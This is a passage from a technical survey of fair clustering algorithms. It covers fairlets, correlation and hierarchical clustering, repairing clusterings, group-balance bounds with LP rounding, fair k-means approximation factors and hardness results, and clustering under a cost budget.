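On the Bank data, the fairlets had a slightly lower objective value, but the final clustering had a higher one. The first three datasets have only two to five attributes, which suits a grid-based method. The 1990 census data have 25, and finding the fairlets took 349 seconds of the 750-second running time.

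### Correlation clustering

In correlation clustering, the input labels each pair of points as similar or dissimilar instead of giving distances. The cost of a clustering is the number of dissimilar pairs inside clusters plus the number of similar pairs split between clusters. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance.

In correlation clustering, the labels that mark pairs of points as similar or dissimilar need not satisfy anything like the triangle inequality, so one member of a fairlet cannot represent the others. *Fair Correlation Clustering* (Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues, 2020) uses a majority vote instead. It labels two fairlets as similar if most of the pairs between them are similar, and weights each label by the number of pairs in the majority. An ordinary correlation clustering algorithm then groups the fairlets.

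For example, let A and B be red and C and D blue. The pairs A–B, B–C and C–D are similar, and the other three are dissimilar. The best colorblind clustering is {A, B} and {C, D}, with a cost of 1 for splitting B from C. Suppose the fairlets are {A, C} and {B, D}. Each contains a dissimilar pair, and three of the four pairs between them are similar, so the algorithm merges them. The merged cluster contains all three dissimilar pairs and has a cost of 3, the lowest possible when every cluster must have equal numbers of red and blue points.

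To find good fairlets, Ahmadian and colleagues describe each point by its list of labels and measure the distance between two points by how many entries differ. This distance is a metric, so the fairlet algorithms for k-median apply. The approximation factor is 256 if no color may make up more than half of a cluster. For C equally common colors that must have equal shares, the paper states a factor of 16.48C², but its own lemmas add up to 20.48C² + 4.12, which for two colors is about 86 instead of 66. The measured results were much better than these bounds. On seven two-color graphs of products and texts, the fair clusterings got 23% of pairs wrong on average, compared with 14% for a local search that ignored color.

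Later algorithms have much lower approximation factors. Friggstad and Mousavi achieve a factor of 6.18 for two equally common colors, according to *Fair Correlation Clustering in Forests* (2023). In *Improved Approximation for Fair Correlation Clustering*, Ahmadian and Negahbani (2022) allow small violations of the color limits. When each color is limited to half of a cluster, they prove a factor of 4 + 1/ε by letting a color's share reach (1 + ε)/2 and permitting single-point clusters. With ε = 0.1, a color can make up 55% of a cluster and the factor is 14.

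### Hierarchical clustering

A hierarchical clustering is a tree of nested clusters. *Fair, Polylog-Approximate Low-Cost Hierarchical Clustering* (Knittel, Springer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news archive in which broad search terms correspond to large clusters and narrow terms to small ones. Without a balance requirement, a search for global warming might return only articles from liberal sources.

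Fairlets fit this problem well. If the lowest clusters are fairlets, every larger cluster in the tree is balanced too, because merging preserves balance. Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hierarchical Clustering*, use this to build a fair tree in two steps, first finding fairlets and then running a standard hierarchical algorithm on them. How well this works depends on the objective:

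- **Value**, to be maximized, is the sum over all pairs of their distance times the size of the smallest cluster containing both. The fair tree achieves nearly 2/3 of the optimum when the fairlets are small compared with the dataset.
- **Revenue**, also to be maximized, is the sum of each pair's similarity times the number of points outside that cluster. The guarantee is (1/3)(1 − 2m/n), where m is the size of the largest fairlet.
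- **Cost**, to be minimized, is the sum of each pair's similarity times the size of that cluster. For two colors, the approximation factor is O(n^(5/6)·log^(5/4) n).

For value and revenue, the guarantees are almost as good as those of the standard algorithm without fairness, because few pairs of points share a fairlet. In experiments on census and bank data, the fair trees kept at least 99% of the standard algorithm's value. Cost is much harder, because a colorblind tree can give two very similar points their own cluster, while a fair tree may have to put them in a far larger one if they have the same color. For a million points, the stated approximation factor for cost exceeds n even if the hidden constant is 1, and a factor of order n is trivial to achieve.

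Knittel and colleagues improved the result for cost by abandoning fairlets. They start from an ordinary low-cost tree, move branches until the clusters just below the root have similar sizes, and merge some of these clusters to mix the colors. They then repeat this one level down. The procedure multiplies the original tree's approximation factor by only O(log² n) and keeps each color's share within a range instead of at an exact ratio.

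### Repairing an existing clustering

An organization may want to balance an existing clustering with as few changes as possible. *Towards Fair Representation* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem closest fair clustering. It measures change by counting the pairs of points that are together in one clustering but apart in the other. Every new cluster must have the same ratio of colors as the whole dataset.

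For two equally common colors, they find the best repair in O(n log n) time:

1. In each cluster, keep as many red–blue pairs as possible together and remove the surplus points of the more common color.
2. Take the smallest surplus group and combine it with the same number of points from the smallest surplus group of the other color. Repeat until no surplus is left.

Suppose a bank's first segment has 5 women and 2 men, its second has 1 woman and 3 men, and its third has 2 women and 3 men. The first step splits off the surplus 3 women, 2 men and 1 man, which leaves balanced segments of 4, 2 and 4 people. The second step combines the single man with one of the women, and the two men with the other two women. The repair separates 22 pairs of people and brings 5 new pairs together, so its distance is 27. Moving all three surplus men into the first segment would give a distance of 31.

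The bank now has five segments instead of three, because the problem does not limit the number of clusters. The problem also uses no information about how similar the people are beyond what the original clustering reflects.

If the two colors are not equally common, finding the closest fair clustering is NP-hard. Chakraborty and colleagues prove an approximation factor of 17 when the ratio of one color to the other is a whole number, and 33 for other ratios. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that with three or more colors, the problem is NP-hard even if all are equally common. It gives an approximation factor of O(C^3.81) for C colors, regardless of how unequal the groups are.

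Repair also gives a simple algorithm for fair correlation clustering, which clusters without regard to color and then repairs the result. If the two steps have approximation factors β and γ, the whole algorithm has a factor of at most β + γ + βγ. Chatterjee (2025), in *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering*, cites β = 1.437 for ordinary correlation clustering. For two equally common colors the repair is exact, so γ = 1 and the overall factor is about 3.87, well below Friggstad and Mousavi's 6.18.

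### Combining several clusterings

Consensus clustering combines several clusterings of the same people into one that is as close as possible to all of them. A social network might group its users once by age and once by food preferences, then combine the two groupings into a single set of communities with a balanced mix of men and women.

The method in *Towards Fair Representation* repairs each input clustering and returns the repaired version with the lowest total distance to all the inputs. Let F* be the best fair consensus, D the input closest to it, and δ the distance between them. The repaired version of D is at most γδ from D, and therefore at most (1 + γ)δ from F*. Every input is at least δ from F*, so its distance to the repaired version is at most (2 + γ) times its distance to F*. For two colors, the factor 2 + γ is 3, 19 or 35, depending on the ratio of the colors.

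This method has to store every input. *A Generic Framework for Fair Consensus Clustering in Streams* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reads the inputs one at a time and keeps only a random sample, whose size grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. Its approximation factor is γ + 1.995, or γ + 1.92 if all the inputs can be stored.

### A mixture model without fairlets

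Fairlet methods have to assign each person to a cluster individually, and those assignments do not carry over to new people. In *Fair Model-Based Clustering*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead fit a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from k overlapping probability distributions, such as bell curves. Each distribution is a cluster, and the model gives the probability that a person with certain attributes belongs to it. In the simplest version, ten clusters in 25 dimensions require 260 parameters, regardless of the number of people: 250 coordinates for the centers, nine independent weights and one common spread.

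The algorithm looks for parameters that maximize the likelihood of the data minus a penalty for unfairness. The penalty is proportional to the gap, the largest difference in any cluster between the share of one group assigned to it and the share of the other. If a cluster receives 12% of all women and 9% of all men, its difference is 0.03. A small gap does not guarantee good balance in small clusters, because a cluster with 1% of the women and no men has a difference of only 0.01 but a balance of 0.

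Because the gap is an average over people, a random sample is enough to estimate it. Once fitted, the model can also assign new applicants using only their other attributes, though the bank would still need to know the sex of the people in the data used for fitting. Unlike fairlets, the model guarantees neither a minimum balance nor a cost close to the optimum.

Park and colleagues tested the mixture model on the 1990 census data. It took 253 seconds on average, compared with 2,218 for the tree-based fairlet method and 5,053 for VFC, which adds a different fairness penalty to the clustering cost. At a gap close to zero, the mixture model also had a lower cost than the fairlet method. VFC had slightly better trade-offs between cost and fairness, but could not reach a gap below 0.06 on bank data.

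In the census test, the mixture model reached a balance of 0.896, compared with 0.94 for the dataset as a whole. Fitting the model to a random 5% of the records and then assigning the rest raised the cost by about 1% and lowered the balance to 0.883.

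## Balance for several and overlapping groups

A bank may have to watch sex, age and ethnicity at the same time, and every applicant belongs to a group of each kind. The fairlets of Chierichetti and colleagues handle only one division into two colors. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, replaced the single balance figure with two bounds per group. If |C| is the size of a cluster and |C_i| the number of its members from group i, every cluster must satisfy

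β_i · |C| ≤ |C_i| ≤ α_i · |C| for every group i.

The lower bound β_i prevents a group from being underrepresented in a cluster, and the upper bound α_i prevents it from being overrepresented. The groups may overlap, and Δ is the largest number of groups any one person belongs to. It is 1 for disjoint groups and 2 if the bank tracks sex and age. Dickerson and colleagues call this group-balance constraint the most prominent notion of group fairness in clustering.

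### What a single ratio cannot express

Balance sets the same limits for both colors, which suits groups of similar size but not a small minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the bank requires a balance of 1/19, so that each color makes up between 5% and 95% of every cluster. The bank could then put 47 minority applicants into a cluster of 50 and the other 53 into a cluster of 950. Requiring the minority's share of every cluster to be between 8% and 12.5% would rule this out.

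A ratio of two colors also ignores every other attribute. Suppose a bank clusters four applicants with k = 2: a young woman, a young man, an older woman and an older man. Splitting them by age gives a perfect balance of 1 between the sexes, but each cluster contains only one age group. Pairing the young woman with the older man, and the older woman with the young man, balances both attributes, but one cluster still has no older woman. If the bank wants to protect older women, it can make them a separate group, which raises Δ from 2 to 3. With any lower bound above zero on their share of each cluster, the only fair clustering puts all four people together.

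In real data too, balancing clusters by one attribute can leave them unbalanced by another. When Bera and colleagues balanced the clients of a Portuguese bank by marital status, the clusters became badly unbalanced between clients with and without a credit default. In US census data, balancing by sex left the clusters unbalanced by race, although balancing by race happened to balance the sexes too.

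Someone has to choose the bounds. For a group that makes up half of the data, Dickerson and colleagues suggest 40% and 60%. Bera and colleagues mostly followed the 80% rule, setting the lower bound at 0.8 times the group's share of the dataset and the upper bound at the share divided by 0.8. That gives 40% to 62.5% for a group that makes up half of the dataset and 8% to 12.5% for one that makes up a tenth. With the 8% to 12.5% range, a cluster of 8 to 12 people satisfies the bounds if it has one member of the group, but no cluster of 13, 14 or 15 people can satisfy them. *KFC* (2020), which presents a k-center algorithm for such bounds, also warns that a malicious user could set them to keep a group's share low in every cluster.

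### Colorblind centers and a fair assignment

Fairlets are hard to generalize to this setting. As Bercea and colleagues point out, it is unclear what a fairlet would even look like when each of several colors has a range, because sets of very different sizes and compositions can satisfy the bounds. Bera and colleagues avoid the question with a method in three steps:

1. Run any ordinary clustering algorithm without regard to the groups, and keep its centers.
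2. Find the cheapest fair assignment to these centers, allowing people to be split among several of them.
3. Round the result so that each person has one center.

The second step is a linear program, which means that it minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms for such problems exist. Let x(v, c) be the fraction of person v that goes to center c. For k-median, the program minimizes the sum of d(v, c) · x(v, c) over all people and centers. Each person's fractions must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and for each center and group,

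β_i · Σ x(v, c) ≤ Σ x(v, c) over members of group i ≤ α_i · Σ x(v, c),

where the outer sums run over everyone. For k-means, squared distances replace distances. For k-center, the algorithm tries different thresholds and sets x(v, c) to zero if v and c are farther apart than the threshold.

The fractions matter even with three points on a line. Suppose blue points lie at 0 and 10, a red point lies at 5, the centers are at 0 and 10, and every cluster must be exactly one-third red. The linear program assigns half of the red point to each center, so each cluster contains one blue point and half a red one, and the total distance is 5. If points can't be split, all three must go in one cluster, and the total distance is 15.

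### The ρ + 2 bound

Centers chosen without regard to the groups cannot be too bad a starting point. Let ρ be the approximation factor of the ordinary algorithm, and let OPT be the cost of the best fair clustering. Suppose we move each cluster in the best fair clustering, as a whole, to the chosen center nearest to its own center. If any clusters end up at the same center, they merge, which preserves both the bounds and balance.

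Now follow one person v. Let o be v's center in the optimal fair clustering, a the center that the colorblind algorithm gave v, and c the chosen center nearest to o. Since c is at least as close to o as a is,

d(v, c) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, c) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, a) ≤ 2 · d(v, o) + d(v, a).

Summed over everyone, the first term contributes 2·OPT. The second contributes the cost of the colorblind clustering, which is at most ρ times the colorblind optimum and therefore at most ρ·OPT. So some fair assignment to the chosen centers has cost at most (ρ + 2)·OPT, and the linear program finds one whose cost is no higher.

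The k-median factor of about 1.736 from October 2026 gives a bound of about 3.74. For k-means, the argument applies to the square root of the cost, so the factor for the cost itself is (2 + √ρ)². This distinction is easy to miss because Bera and colleagues state ρ + 2 for all three objectives.

### Rounding and additive violation

The bank cannot put 60% of an applicant into one segment and 40% into another. A clustering has additive violation λ if every group's count in every cluster is within λ people of its permitted range:

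β_i · |C| − λ ≤ |C_i| ≤ α_i · |C| + λ.

Bera and colleagues prove that rounding never increases the clustering objective and violates the balance constraints by at most 4Δ + 3 people. Suppose the linear program sends 9.6 people to a center, 4.5 of them women. The targets for rounding are then 9 or 10 people and 4 or 5 women. When groups overlap, it may be impossible to meet all such targets at once. The rounding procedure therefore solves a linear program with these targets, fixes everyone whose assignment is already whole, and drops a target once at most 2(Δ + 1) of the people it counts are still split between centers. It then repeats these steps with the rest.

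By a theorem of Király, Lau and Singh, every count ends up at most 2Δ + 1 outside its target range. Rounding a target up can add one more person, so a group may have up to 2Δ + 2 people too many. The cluster may also be up to 2Δ + 1 people smaller than planned, which lowers the group's limit by at most the same amount. In total, a group can exceed its limit by at most 4Δ + 3 people.

If the bank tracks sex and ethnicity, Δ is 2 and the violation can reach 11. For disjoint groups, a different rounding method lowers the bound from 7 to 3. *Relax and Merge* (Song, Mo and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of 2 for such groups. The table shows how many members of a group a cluster may have under the 80% bounds.

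| Cluster size | Group's share of the dataset | No violation | Violation of 2 | Violation of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4–6 | 2–8 | 0–10 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 400–625 | 398–627 | 389–636 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 80–125 | 78–127 | 69–136 |

In the cluster of 1,000, a violation of 11 changes the permitted shares by about one percentage point. In the cluster of 10, it removes the constraint. A group can be absent from a cluster whenever β_i · |C| is no larger than the violation. With a lower bound of 8% and a violation of 11, this can happen in any cluster of up to 137 people. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, it can happen even in a cluster of 1,000, where the lower bound requires only eight members.

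The measured violations were much smaller. With two attributes and 2 to 10 clusters, they never exceeded 1.54 people on the bank data, 1.89 on the census data and 3.02 on credit card data, whereas colorblind clustering of the census data missed the bounds by up to 773 people. More than 99% of the linear program's variables were already whole numbers, so few needed rounding. The fair clusterings had an objective value at most 15% higher than the colorblind ones. Clustering 500,000 census records into three groups took just under 30 minutes on a laptop. When Bera and colleagues required whole numbers from the start, the solver found no solution for 40,000 records within an hour.

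Their method also achieved lower k-median costs than fairlets did. On samples of the same size as in the 2017 experiments, with k = 20 and a required balance of 1/2, the cost was 243,000, compared with 555,000 for fairlets, on the bank data and 4.24 million, compared with 36.5 million, on the census data. The samples may have differed and the new method allows small violations of balance, but neither is likely to explain the eightfold gap on the census data.

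### Essentially fair clusterings

Bercea and colleagues had independently developed a similar method for disjoint groups in 2018. They also start from a colorblind solution, but their linear program chooses centers as well as assignments. They then move all assignments from each fractional center to a nearby center in the colorblind solution.

| Objective | Factor proved in 2018 |
|---|---|
| k-center | 3 |
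| k-median | 4.675 |
| k-means | 62.856 |

For k-center, the factor is 3 instead of ρ + 2 = 4 because the centers are data points. Every optimal center is therefore within the colorblind radius, at most 2·OPT, of a chosen center, and any point in the optimal center's cluster is at most OPT farther away. The k-means factor is so large because the proof repeatedly applies a weakened triangle inequality for squared distances. With the same colorblind algorithm (ρ = 6.357), the formula (2 + √ρ)² gives about 20.4.

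Their clusters are essentially fair, meaning each is a rounded version of a fractional fair cluster. The number of people of each color and the total number of people are the fractional values rounded up or down. A minimum-cost flow finds such a rounding. This works because each person counts toward only one color, so each unit of flow can pass through a node for that color and then a node for the whole cluster.

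Bercea and colleagues report a violation of at most one person per color, measured against the fractional cluster. Bera and colleagues instead use the actual size of the rounded cluster. By that measure, the same clusters have a violation below 2, since both the color's count and the total may be off by almost one. The bound of 2 in *Relax and Merge* is therefore no tighter than what the 2018 rounding already achieved.

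Rounding a cluster's total size as well as its count of each color gives small colors extra protection. Suppose a dataset has 500 people of one color and 10 people of each of 50 other colors. A fractional cluster of slightly under 100 people would contain just under one person of each small color. If the only guarantee were that each color's count is off by less than one, the cluster could lose all 50 small colors. When the total is also rounded, it can fall only to 99, and the large color can rise only to 50, so at least 49 people of the small colors remain.

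For k-center, Bercea and colleagues can also avoid all violations if every cluster must have exactly the dataset's ratio of colors. Their algorithm places centers far enough apart for each to have a complete set of people in the right ratio nearby. It links the centers in a tree, and each center passes its parent any people who do not fill another complete set. This gives an approximation factor of 5, down from the previous best of 14.

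### Fair k-means from factor 9 to factor 5

If the dimension is fixed, ordinary k-means has algorithms with factor 1 + ε, so ρ is practically 1 and (2 + √ρ)² is 9. The remaining loss comes almost entirely from choosing centers without regard to the groups. Song and colleagues instead use the fairness constraints to choose the centers:

1. Build a large set of candidate centers that has a point close to the mean of every possible subset of the data. In fixed dimension, a construction by Matoušek needs only about n candidates, up to a factor that depends on ε and the dimension.
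2. Solve the linear program for a fair assignment to all the candidates, ignoring the limit of k centers.
3. Replace each of the resulting small clusters, or fragments, by its mean, weighted by the number of people in it.
4. Run ordinary k-means on these means to get k centers.
5. Solve the linear program again to assign people to the k centers.

The fragments cost at most (1 + ε)·OPT because the candidates include a good center for each optimal cluster. The fragments are also fair, so merging them in step 4 gives fair clusters.

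The cost of merging depends on a basic property of squared distances. If one moves the center of a cluster away from its mean, the cost rises by exactly the cluster's weight times the squared distance moved. The final cost is therefore at most the cost of the fragments plus the k-means cost of their means. To bound the k-means cost, compare it with sending the means to the optimal fair centers. For a person p in a fragment with mean m, and p's optimal center o,

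‖m − o‖² ≤ 2‖m − p‖² + 2‖p − o‖².

The sum over everyone is at most twice the fragments' cost plus 2·OPT, or about 4·OPT. The algorithm in step 4 multiplies this by ρ, so the total factor is 1 + 4ρ, which is 5 in fixed dimension. For two equally large groups, Schmidt and colleagues had earlier reached a factor of 5.5ρ + 1, or 6.5.

### The drift penalty and factor 3

In September 2026, Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, lowered the factor to 2ρ + 1, which is 3 in fixed dimension. They replace the inequality above with the exact identity

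‖m − o‖² = ‖m − p‖² + ‖p − o‖² + 2(m − p)·(p − o).

Without the last term, the merging step would add about 2·OPT to the objective instead of 4·OPT, and the total factor would be 3. The last term is harmful when the fragment's mean lies on the far side of p from the optimal center. The algorithm cannot check this directly because the optimal centers are unknown.

It can, however, measure how far the fragments move people from their original positions. Each person moves to the mean of their fragment or, if split among several, to the average of those fragments' means, weighted by the person's fractions. The drift is the sum of the squared distances that people move. In the three-point example, the two fragments have means 1.67 and 8.33. The red point at 5 is split equally between them, so it stays at 5 and adds nothing to the drift. The two blue points each move by 1.67, so the drift is about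 5.6.

The new relaxation minimizes the cost of the fragments plus a multiple of the drift. The multiple is ρ/(1 + ρ), or one-half when ρ = 1. Why this helps is easiest to see for ρ = 1 and an exact minimum. Let F be the cost of the fragments, D the drift, and A the sum of the terms (m − p)·(p − o), weighted by the fractions. By the identity, the final cost is at most

F + (F + OPT + 2A) = OPT + 2(F + A).

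Now imagine moving a tiny fraction of everyone from the fragments to the optimal clusters. The fragments' cost changes at the rate OPT − F. Everyone's average position moves toward their optimal center, which changes the drift at the rate −2(D + A). At the minimum, no such change can lower the objective F + D/2, so

OPT − F − (D + A) ≥ 0.

Therefore F + A is at most OPT − D, and the final cost is at most 3·OPT − 2D. If the harmful term were large, the algorithm could still lower its objective by mixing in some of the optimal solution, so the term cannot be large at the minimum. The algorithm does not need the optimal solution as input.

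Because the drift is quadratic, a single linear program cannot minimize the new objective. In each round, the algorithm instead solves a linear program to find a promising fair assignment and mixes a small fraction of it into the current one, which keeps the result fair. It stops when no candidate offers much improvement, having solved a number of linear programs proportional to (ρ/ε)², and then clusters the fragments' means as before.

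The factor 2ρ + 1 also holds in higher dimensions. If the k-means algorithm accepts weighted points, setting ρ to the Euclidean k-means factor of 11/3 gives about 8.3, compared with 15.3 for the method of Bera and colleagues. The method also handles other constraints that still hold after scaling and merging, such as requiring at least one mentor for every three trainees in each project team.

### Why a factor below 3 is NP-hard on a line

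Ordinary k-means on a line is easy, so any hardness must come from the fairness constraints. Cheng and colleagues show that, with these constraints, approximating the problem on a line within any factor below 3 is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a problem called label cover. Its input is a network of left and right nodes, each of which must receive one label from a fixed list. Each link has a rule that determines which label its right node needs, given the label of its left node. It is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labeling satisfies every rule from those where every labeling satisfies only a tiny fraction of the rules.

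The reduction to clustering represents each possible label of a left node by a pair of points, each of large weight M, one unit apart. Different pairs are placed far from each other. A node with 20 possible labels has 40 points but only 39 centers, so one pair must share a center. The best position for the shared center is the pair's midpoint, which gives a clustering cost of 2M · (1/2)² = M/2. This pair indicates the node's label.

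Additional points of negligible weight, together with the protected groups, force the choices at the two ends of each link to agree with its rule. If a labeling satisfies every link, each left node can choose a single label and pay M/2. If no labeling satisfies more than a few links, most left nodes can meet the constraints only by spreading their choice over many labels. Suppose a pair that keeps two centers carries a small fraction t of the choice. In effect, this moves weight 2Mt to the midpoint of the pair:

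- Moving this weight from the two ends to the midpoint costs 2Mt · (1/2)² = Mt/2.
- The pair's centers have to stay near its ends to serve the remaining weight, so serving the weight at the midpoint costs about another Mt/2.

Over all such pairs, the fractions add up to nearly 1, so these costs total about M. One pair still has to share a center, which adds M/2. The node's total cost is therefore about 3M/2, three times as much as before. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 3 could distinguish the two cases and so solve an NP-hard problem.

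The proof has to express its rules as bounds on group shares. For example, to require that a cluster contain at least as much of point x as of point y, the proof replaces every point with two copies and forms a group containing both copies of x, no copy of y and one copy of every other point. If both copies of each point are divided among the clusters in the same way, the group makes up at least half of a cluster exactly when the cluster contains at least as much of x as of y. Additional groups force the copies to be divided this way.

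This construction uses up to the order of n² overlapping groups for n points. It does not rule out a better factor for a few disjoint groups, such as the bank's men and women. Cheng and colleagues report that ChatGPT materially helped with the hardness proof and parts of the algorithm's analysis.

### Fractional assignments and whole people

The matching bounds concern fractional assignments in fixed dimension. The algorithm finds at most k centers and a fractional assignment that meets every bound exactly, at a cost of at most 3 + ε times the fractional optimum. Splitting people can only lower the optimum, so the cost is also at most 3 + ε times the optimum for whole people. Under the hardness result, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee less than 3 times the optimum for whole people, even if its output may split them.

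The lower bound thus also applies when each person must be assigned whole to one cluster, but the algorithm does not match it in that case without violating the fairness bounds. Rounding the algorithm's output keeps the centers and does not raise the cost, but it can violate the bounds by up to 2 for disjoint groups and 4Δ + 3 for overlapping ones. In the hard instances on the line, some points belong to more groups than there are points. Δ therefore exceeds the number of points, so allowing a violation of 4Δ + 3 would permit any clustering.

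The three-point example shows how much allowing the violation can reduce the k-means cost. The fractional cost with two centers is about 16.7. Assigning the whole red point to either center keeps that cost, but one cluster is then half red and the other has no red point. The only exactly fair clustering of whole points puts all three into one cluster, with a cost of 50. Bercea and colleagues prove that for some bounds, the gap between a linear program that also chooses the centers and the best exact solution can grow in proportion to n² for k-means. An exact algorithm therefore needs a better benchmark than that program's value.

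Song and colleagues achieve exact fairness while assigning each person entirely to one cluster when the groups are disjoint and equally large, and every cluster must contain equal numbers from each. They form fairlets with one person per group and cluster the fairlets' means, which gives an approximation factor of 2 + 6ρ, or 8 in fixed dimension. They leave open how to get an approximation for general bounds without violating them.

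For a bank that can tolerate a violation of one or two people, the practical risk is in small segments. A minimum segment size would limit this risk, but mixing can violate the minimum because it scales clusters down. It is also an open question whether the drift method can be adapted to minimum sizes.

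## Limits on the clustering quality lost to balance

Requiring balance can raise the cost of a clustering by any factor. The earlier example of two pairs on a line shows this if the red points are at 0 and 1 and the blue points are at D and D + 1, with D large and k = 2. Colorblind k-center pairs the neighbors, for a cost of 1. The best balanced clustering pairs 0 with D and 1 with D + 1, for a cost of D. The price of fairness is therefore D, which grows without limit as the groups move apart. It is also D for k-median, and D² for k-means with centers at the cluster means.

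These figures use the rule of Chierichetti and colleagues that a center belongs to its own cluster. Without this rule, the balanced k-center cost would be D − 1, which is still unbounded.

Lowering the required balance does not help with these four points, because any requirement above zero forces both colors into every cluster. With larger groups, it helps for some objectives. Suppose there are 1,000 red points near 0 and 1,000 blue points near D. The k-center objective rises to about D if even one point is assigned to a center across the gap, while the k-median objective rises by about D for each such point. Requiring equal numbers of each color in both clusters forces 1,000 of these assignments, while requiring each color to make up at least 10% of each cluster forces only 200.

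An approximation factor does not limit this loss, because it is measured against the best fair clustering. If D is 1,000, the colorblind clustering has an objective value of 1 and the best fair clustering has a value of 1,000. Even an exact algorithm would therefore return a clustering with 1,000 times the colorblind value, and a factor of 3 guarantees only a value of at most 3,000. Reducing the factor for fair k-means from 9 to 3 brought algorithms closer to the fair optimum, but the objective value of that optimum may still be far too high.

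### Setting the budget first

In *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost*, Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2021) reverse the problem by having the analyst set the highest acceptable cost, U, and the algorithm make the clusters as balanced as it can within that limit. They note that the business-necessity defense allows this, since it can cover a loss in quality.

A tight budget may rule out every fair clustering, so the group-balance constraint has to give way. For each group i, let z_i be the smallest number for which every cluster satisfies

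(β_i − z_i) · |C| ≤ |C_i| ≤ (α_i + z_i) · |C|.

If women must make up at least 40% of every cluster and the worst cluster has 34%, their violation is 0.06. There are three ways to combine the violations of different groups:

- **Group-utilitarian:** minimize their sum.
- **Group-egalitarian:** minimize the largest one.
- **Group-leximin:** minimize the largest one, then the second largest, and so on.

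Suppose one clustering has violations of 0.10, 0 and 0 for three groups, and another has 0.06 for each. The first is better under the utilitarian objective, because its violations sum to 0.10 rather than 0.18, but the second is better under the other two objectives.

How much a larger budget improves balance depends on where the points are. In the four-point example, any budget below D leaves a single-color cluster, with a violation of 1/2, and a budget of D removes the violation. Esmaeili and colleagues also describe inputs where balance improves gradually. An example is red points at 1 to 5 and blue points at 6 to 10, with two k-center clusters, centers anywhere on the line and a required share of exactly one-half.

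| Budget (largest distance) | Lowest possible violation |
|---|---|
| 2 (colorblind optimum) | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 3.5 | 0 |

### Why the best balance is hard to find

The reversed problem is NP-hard. If U equals the cost of the best fair clustering, an algorithm that minimizes the violation returns that clustering.

Even approximating the lowest possible violation is hard when clusters can be small. Let L(U) be the size of the smallest cluster across all clusterings with cost at most U. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the cost at most U and always come within 1/(8·L(U)) of the lowest possible egalitarian violation. For the utilitarian objective, the limit is the number of groups divided by 8·L(U).

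The proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. Each set becomes a red center with three blue points attached to it. Each element becomes a blue point that, within the budget, can go only to the center of a set that contains it. There is also one spare red point for every three elements, and it can go to any center. Every cluster must be exactly one-quarter red.

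A center with its three attached points already meets this requirement. It still meets it after taking other points only if those are all three of its elements and one spare red point. A clustering without violations therefore exists if and only if an exact cover exists. The smallest possible violation is 1/28, which occurs when a center takes two elements and one spare red point, so that two of its seven points are red. An algorithm with an error below 1/32 would therefore have to find a clustering without violations whenever one exists.

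The smallest cluster in these instances has four points, which is where 1/32 = 1/(8·4) comes from. The proof does not show how the unavoidable error changes when all clusters are large.

In all three objectives, a group's violation depends only on its worst cluster. This is a weakness because, when the budget allows no improvement there, improving the other clusters does not lower the violation. Summing the violations over all clusters would fix this, but even when the centers are given, approximating that sum to within an error of n^c is NP-hard for every constant c below 1.

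The problem may also be hard when U is large. An algorithm that could find the best balance whenever U was at least some multiple of the colorblind optimum would also approximate ordinary fair clustering without violating any of its bounds. Doing so for general bounds is an open problem.

### An algorithm for a given budget

Esmaeili and colleagues build on the method of colorblind centers and a fair assignment. Let ρ be the approximation factor of the colorblind algorithm.

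1. Run the colorblind algorithm and keep its centers.
2. Choose a trial violation for each group. Use a linear program to check whether a fractional assignment can meet the loosened bounds at a cost of at most (2 + ρ)·U.
3. Search a grid of trial values, spaced ε apart, for the best combination that works.
4. Round the assignment with a minimum-cost flow.

The trial values are necessary because z_i is multiplied by the cluster size, which is also a variable, and a linear program cannot contain products of variables. For the egalitarian objective, all groups get the same trial value, and a binary search with ε = 1/128 solves about seven linear programs. For the utilitarian objective, the number of programs can grow as (1/ε) to the power of the number of groups minus one, which is about 268 million for five groups with the same ε. For the leximin objective, there is only a heuristic.

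The egalitarian violation is at most ε + 2/L(U′) above the lowest possible with budget U, where U′ = (2 + ρ)·U. The ε comes from the grid and the 2/L(U′) from rounding. The cost bound follows from the same argument as the ρ + 2 bound for fair clustering, and merging clusters does not increase any group's violation.

The factor 2 + ρ is a serious drawback for a bank with a firm budget, because even the best k-median algorithm gives a guarantee of only 3.74 times that budget. If the bank sets U at 20% above the colorblind optimum, the guarantee allows almost 4.5 times that optimum. The bank could stay within U by running steps 2 to 4 with U itself, but the result would then be near-optimal only among assignments to the same centers.

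The larger budget may also permit smaller clusters. In the exact-cover instances, L(U) is 4 but L(U′) can be 1 for k-center, so the error bound is above 2, although no violation can exceed 1.

The clusters in the experiments were much larger. Esmaeili and colleagues ran k-means on 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, 20,000 from the 1990 census and 30,000 from credit card clients. In the main experiments, the smallest cluster had 159 people, so rounding could add at most 1.3 percentage points to a violation. In k-median tests on samples of 1,000, the smallest had only 15 people, so rounding could add up to 13 points.

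The budget started at the colorblind cost and increased in steps. When each sex's share of a cluster could deviate by up to 10% from its share of the data, the sum of the two violations fell below 0.1 and eventually came close to zero. The same budget produced more balanced clusters when k was smaller. With five racial groups or three age groups, some groups needed a larger budget than others before their violations shrank.

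### The price measured by Bera and colleagues

On real data, fairness constraints often reduce clustering quality only modestly. Bera and colleagues measured an increase of at most 15% in the k-means objective, with up to ten clusters and two attributes balanced under the 80% bounds. The table shows the increase for each dataset.

| Dataset | Records | Attributes used for distance | Balanced by | Extra cost |
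|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,521 | age, account balance, call duration | marital status, credit default | up to 15% |
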